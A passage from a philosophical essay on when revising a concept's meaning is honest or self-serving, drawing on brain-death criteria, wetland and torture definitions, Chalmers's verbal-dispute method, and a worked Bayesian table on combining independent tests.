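It follows that feminists should want there to be no women in this sense, because they want nobody to be subordinate on such grounds. Haslanger knows that most people don't use the word this way. Her analysis is for those who want to explain and end lasting inequalities between the sexes.

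This differs from motivated drift because its purpose is public. Readers can check whether the definition serves that purpose, and those who reject the purpose know they have no reason to adopt the definition. But the difference also depends on which purposes count as "legitimate", and the seller who wanted houses on the plain to count as "safe" presumably thought selling houses was a legitimate purpose.

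Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, offers a way to decide whether people should accept a concept. The concept has authority for them to the extent that it meets their needs, which depend on what they care about, what they can do, and their circumstances. For example, people care about fairness and about running their own lives, but they can't foresee everything their actions will lead to, and they live in a world where helping a stranger across the road may end in the stranger's death. They therefore need the concept of a voluntary action, which limits blame mainly to what was under a person's control.

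Nobody has to have intended this. Queloz (2026) adds that such needs can come from pressures people neither know about nor want, and that starting from needs is especially useful when technology is changing quickly. The ventilator, for example, created a need for a way to tell whether treatment could still help a patient whose heart was beating.

On this account, a need counts only if it comes from concerns that people would still endorse after well-informed reflection, including on how they came to have those concerns. Queloz recognises that a concept may serve somebody else's concerns at its users' expense. For instance, an authoritarian government may promote a concept of legitimacy whose criteria it is certain to meet. Citizens who find out why they have this concept have a reason to stop using it, even if they applied it correctly.

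The account is less helpful when groups reflect carefully and still care about different things, as landowners and conservationists may. Queloz accepts that a concept can then have authority for one group but not the other. This is reasonable for a word that people can choose whether to use, but a legal definition of "wetland" binds both groups. At a minimum, someone who defends such a definition should be able to justify it to the people it disadvantages.

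### Is organ supply a payoff or a purpose?

A revision can benefit the people a reviser serves. Joseph Murray and John Merrill treated patients with failing kidneys, so organs were a benefit of this kind for the Harvard proposal, even if the two men wanted nothing for themselves. Organs are also a social good, since anybody's kidneys may fail. Whether the benefit is private or public therefore doesn't settle whether the revision was honest or motivated. We also have to ask whether supplying organs is one of the purposes of the concept of death.

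It helps to ask whether a revision's benefit depends on the revision being correct. Zoologists gained from a narrower concept of fish only because the animals it covers have a great deal in common. A surgeon can transplant a working heart whether or not the donor was dead, so the need for organs gives people a reason to want a revised concept of death, but no reason to think it correct. Similarly, a shortage of type O blood gives hospitals a reason to look for more donors, but not to relabel type A blood as type O.

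The removal of homosexuality from the manual falls between these examples. Gay people would have gained legal and social standing from it even if psychiatrists had been wrong to make the change. But the change spared them pointless treatment only because they were not ill. If they had been ill, it might have deprived them of treatment they needed. Part of what the activists gained was therefore also a sign that the concept of disorder was working better.

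People may need transplants as much as they need a way to tell when treatment is futile, but an example from Queloz suggests why only the second need should help to decide what "dead" means. A community benefits from sharing knowledge only if its members value truth for its own sake, because nobody could rely on people who told the truth only when it benefited them. The definition of death seems to work similarly. People agree to donate partly because they trust that another patient's need for a heart will not lead a doctor to declare them dead. If demand for organs helped to define death, that trust would be misplaced, and donations might fall once people realised it. The experts surveyed in 2026 were therefore not contradicting themselves when they supported transplantation but wanted death defined without regard to it.

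A concept fails Queloz's condition about reflection if it works only while people don't know how others drew its boundary. A defender of the revision therefore can't meet that condition by saying that donors only have to believe the boundary is independent.

Even a legitimate concern can distort a concept if nothing balances it. If fairness alone shaped the concept of the voluntary, people would deserve blame only for what didn't depend on luck, including luck in their upbringing and character. Philosophers who want this have had to imagine a will that outside forces can't affect, and Queloz argues that the resulting concept serves people worse than the ordinary one. Similarly, if the need for organs alone shaped the concept of death, "dead" would expand to include patients in a deep coma and then perhaps those in a vegetative state. Families told that a relative was dead would then no longer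 learn what they most wanted to know.

So organ supply is a social purpose of transplant medicine but only a side benefit of revising the meaning of "death". The need to know when treatment is futile more plausibly prompted the revision, since it arose before surgeons wanted these patients' organs. Even that need did not strictly require calling these patients dead, because the law could have allowed doctors to stop treating a living patient, as American courts later did.

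### Offering the reviser a new word

William James described a group of people arguing about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. They disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Once they distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

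Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), turns the idea into a method:

1. Forbid both sides to use the disputed word.
2. Ask whether they can state, in other words, something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. Agreement on it, one way or the other, should lead reasonable people to agree on the original question.
3. If they can, the dispute was not merely about the word. If they can't, it probably was.

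There is an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. For example, people whose language had only one moral word might have a real moral dispute that they couldn't state without that word.

If the two sides have given rival definitions, they can number them. For example, "planet₁" could mean a body that dominates its orbit, and "planet₂" a round one. Metzger and Margot can then agree that Pluto is a planet₂ but not a planet₁. They can still disagree about how far a body's orbit explains its geology, which is a question for research. They may also disagree about which sense children should learn, but Chalmers would treat that as a dispute about how to use the word.

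Chalmers's method for disputes can also be used to examine a reviser. We offer the reviser a new word for the new category, with the same definition and criteria, on condition that the old word keeps its old meaning. Someone who only wants a better scientific concept loses little by accepting. Chalmers mentions the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists against Linnaeus that a whale is a fish. Linnaeus could have let the narrator keep "fish" and given his own class another name without making any of his generalisations false. A reviser who refuses the offer must want something that comes with the old word, such as its legal effects or people's attitudes towards it.

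The US Department of Justice would have gained nothing by calling acts above its threshold "extreme torture", because the law forbade all torture. In 1991 the White House could have called land with complete water records "documented wetland", but that would not have helped the president keep his promise about wetlands. The Harvard committee already had another term, "irreversible coma", but Murray crossed it out.

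This test is quick and needs neither a panel nor a long historical record. However, it shows only that the benefit lies in the consequences of the old word, and gay activists would have failed it too. They could hardly have accepted an offer to keep homosexuality on the list of "disorders" and also add it to a new list of "harmless conditions", because employers and officials acted on the word "disorder".

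### Words that should carry their consequences

Chalmers accepts that a dispute about a word can be important when law or morality depends on it, and gives "marriage", "murder" and "torture" as examples. A campaigner for same-sex marriage who refuses a separate word for same-sex couples clearly wants the consequences attached to the word "marriage", but this is no objection to the campaigner's position if those couples are entitled to those consequences.

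Ball goes further and argues that such campaigners need not be changing the meaning of "marriage". They may be right about what the word has meant all along, even though most earlier speakers would have disagreed. The evidence is how people argue. Suppose an opponent says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If the campaigners were giving the word a new meaning, they could reply that this might be true of the old meaning but had nothing to do with theirs. Someone who has decided to call tails "legs" has no reason to argue with people who say that horses have four legs. But campaigners do dispute the opponent's claim, for example by pointing out that couples too old to have children can marry. That reply makes sense only if both sides are talking about the same thing.

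This seems a good account of the marriage debate, but a self-serving reviser can also claim to have discovered what a word meant all along. The Justice Department presented its reading of "torture" as an interpretation of existing law. To tell the two apart, we can ask why the consequences followed in the old cases and whether the same reasons apply to the new ones. If the law lets spouses inherit from each other because they share a life, that reason also covers two women who share a life. The law forbids torture because of what it does to the prisoner, and that reason also covers a great deal of pain that falls short of organ failure.

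Surgeons may take organs from the dead because nobody is left for them to kill or wrong. Avoiding the word "dead" helps us see whether this reason extends to patients who meet neurological criteria. Supporters and critics of the criteria can agree that the patient will never again be conscious or breathe unaided, and that the body may go on working for years. They may still disagree about whether anyone is left whom the surgeons could wrong by removing the heart. This is a real disagreement about morality, and perhaps about what a person is, which the Harvard committee settled in practice by its choice of word.

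### Does the search for neutral judges assume the answer?

To find disinterested judges, we have to know who has something at stake, and this may depend on the concept in dispute. Patients who meet the neurological criteria for death have more at stake than anyone else if they are alive, but may have nothing at stake if they are dead. Psychiatrists faced a similar problem in 1972, when John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, addressed them in disguise. Those who thought homosexuality impaired judgment had reason to doubt his testimony, while those who didn't could regard him as a competent colleague who knew more about the subject than most of his audience.

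A more general version of this objection is that people need concepts to question concepts. In the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, Cappelen argues that it is irresponsible to start an inquiry without first questioning the concepts it uses, but he grants that having to use concepts to do this raises tricky problems. Ludwig Wittgenstein wondered whether anyone could give a reason for a whole way of thinking without already relying on it.

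Queloz replies that nobody has to question every concept at once. People can step back from one concept and examine it much as an anthropologist might, while still using the rest. A historian can establish that Murray transplanted kidneys, and that his patients needed more of them, without taking a view on when death occurs.

An experiment can sometimes avoid the problem. Hooker did not need to find Rorschach experts with no opinion about homosexuality, because the experts did not know which records came from homosexual men. Where nobody can hide the relevant facts, we can apply the test twice, once on each view of the disputed concept. The Harvard committee's proposal benefited transplant surgeons on either view. But whether the committee heard from everyone with a stake depends on the view, because if patients in irreversible coma are alive, the people with the most to lose could not speak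 for themselves. Anyone who uses the test should admit that it can't give a neutral answer on that point.

### Revisers who know the tests

A reviser who knows the tests can arrange to pass them, for example by choosing panel members whose opinions are already known, getting someone else to make the proposal, or searching old books for anything that seems to anticipate the revision. People have long done similar things without a list of tests, as the letter to psychiatrists before the referendum shows.

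Predictions that can fail, and records from before the benefit existed, deserve more weight than panels and precedents because they are much harder to arrange. The 1981 commission could not make brain-dead bodies fail on schedule, and nobody who wanted organs in 1968 could have arranged for Schwab to declare a patient dead in 1954. It helps to ask who picked a panel's members and who wrote its questions.

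A reviser who sets out to pass the tests may also improve the revision. If buyers insist on predictions about floods, a house seller who wants "safe" to pass the test of predictive gain has to offer a category that predicts them. The seller's motive may be no better than before, but the buyers are no longer misled. Gaming the tests therefore distorts our judgment of the reviser's honesty more than our judgment of the revision.

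Sincere revisers are a harder problem. They can learn from a list of tests what a dispassionate observer would ask for, make the kind of biased search that Kunda described, and believe they have checked their own work. Someone other than the reviser should therefore apply the tests, and should set the standard for passing before looking at the results.

### How much several passes are worth

Passing four tests is much stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests rest on different evidence. Suppose that a sound revision has an 80% chance of passing any one test, that an unsound one has a 40% chance, and that we begin by thinking the two equally likely. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier calculation about interested backers.

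| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the revision is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2 | 67% |
| Two passes on separate evidence | 4 | 80% |
| Four passes, with a 50% chance that all rest on the same evidence | 2.8 | 74% |
| Four passes on separate evidence | 16 | 94% |

In the third row, there is a 50% chance that the four tests are really one test and a 50% chance that they are independent. A sound revision then passes all four with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.605. An unsound one passes all four with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴, or about 0.213, so a sound revision is about 2.8 times as likely to pass. Two passes on separate evidence are therefore stronger evidence of soundness than four passes that may all have the same source.

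Several verdicts in the table share a source. The gap in orbital dominance supports the definition of a planet on both the payoff and predictive gain tests. The 1995 panel rejected the wetland proposal and supplied much of the evidence that it classified land badly, so these two failures should count as little more than one. The record of who asked for the change is separate evidence.

The verdict on the removal of homosexuality from the manual depends even more on one source, Hooker's experiment. It provides most of the evidence that the removal passes the tests of predictive gain and disinterested agreement, so a serious fault in the experiment would weaken both results. This makes psychiatrists' later use of Spitzer's rule for other conditions valuable, because it would count in the rule's favour even if the Rorschach results were unreliable.
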